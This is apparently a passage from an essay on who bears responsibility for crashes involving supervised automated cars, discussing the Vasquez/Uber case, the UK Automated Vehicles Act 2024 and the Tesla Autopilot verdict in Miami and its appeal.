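### Accepting the job and choosing the distraction

One could object that what Vasquez could have done in the last few seconds hardly matters, because she took a job that consisted mainly of watching the road and played a television show instead. A lifeguard who watches a film on duty cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not see the swimmer. The objection holds for Vasquez and for drivers who pick up a phone because the car is steering.

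The case for blaming a driver is less convincing when the driver's mind wanders. Drivers do not choose when they stop paying attention, so any blame has to rest on their earlier decision to accept the role of supervising the car. That decision is blameworthy only if they knew, or should have known, how hard the role is. Manufacturers are much more likely to know this than somebody who has just bought a car.

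The company is still partly responsible when an operator chooses to be distracted. The NTSB called Vasquez's behaviour a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that distraction made up 28.7 per cent of the reported contributing factors in crashes involving such vehicles, compared with 9.8 per cent for other vehicles. Journalists may be quicker to mention distraction when a car has automation, so the true difference could be smaller. But a company that knows distraction is common should design for it.

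Two parties can each be fully to blame for the same death, so blaming Uber more does not require blaming Vasquez less. For compensation, however, a court has to decide how much each party pays.

### The British and American answers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with some of these problems in advance. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. A company must answer for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge*, who is not criminally liable for offences such as dangerous driving that arise from how the car drives itself. Users-in-charge must still be fit to drive, and must respond when the car signals them to take over. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

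The Act also requires the car to give the user-in-charge enough time to respond to a request to take over, and to cope safely if they do not. If they ignore the request, they lose their immunity once that time is up. Regulators still have to decide how long is enough, which will be difficult because some people take several times longer than average.

Companies commit an offence if they withhold important safety information, or if their marketing could mislead drivers into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government says it aims to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

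The Act would not have protected Vasquez, and it does not protect someone using a system like Autopilot, because the law treats a person who has to watch the road as a driver. This gives manufacturers a clear choice between building a car that needs no supervision and leaving the driver legally responsible, but it does little for people supervising a car so reliable that they stop paying attention.

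American courts have had to deal with those cases. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he was distracted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). Tesla also pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

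In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that jurors awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

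Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation, so the limit would be about $128 million.

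The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla, because the jury found the driver primarily responsible and because the company did nothing reprehensible. The driver's larger share of responsibility is a weak reason by itself, since it describes how much each side contributed to the crash, not how badly Tesla behaved. A fairer question for the appeal is whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment.

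In 2023, two California juries found for Tesla in trials over Autopilot crashes. Jurors in the first trial accepted the disclosure argument, telling Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself and that distraction was to blame. The Miami jury also thought the driver was mostly to blame, but still held Tesla partly responsible.

The Chamber of Commerce also objects that the Miami verdict would require manufacturers to include safety features that are not standard in the industry. It is right that engineers need to know beforehand what the law requires, and a verdict after a crash is a poor way to tell them. But if following industry practice were a complete defence, a manufacturer could leave out an effective way of keeping drivers attentive just because its competitors had left it out too.
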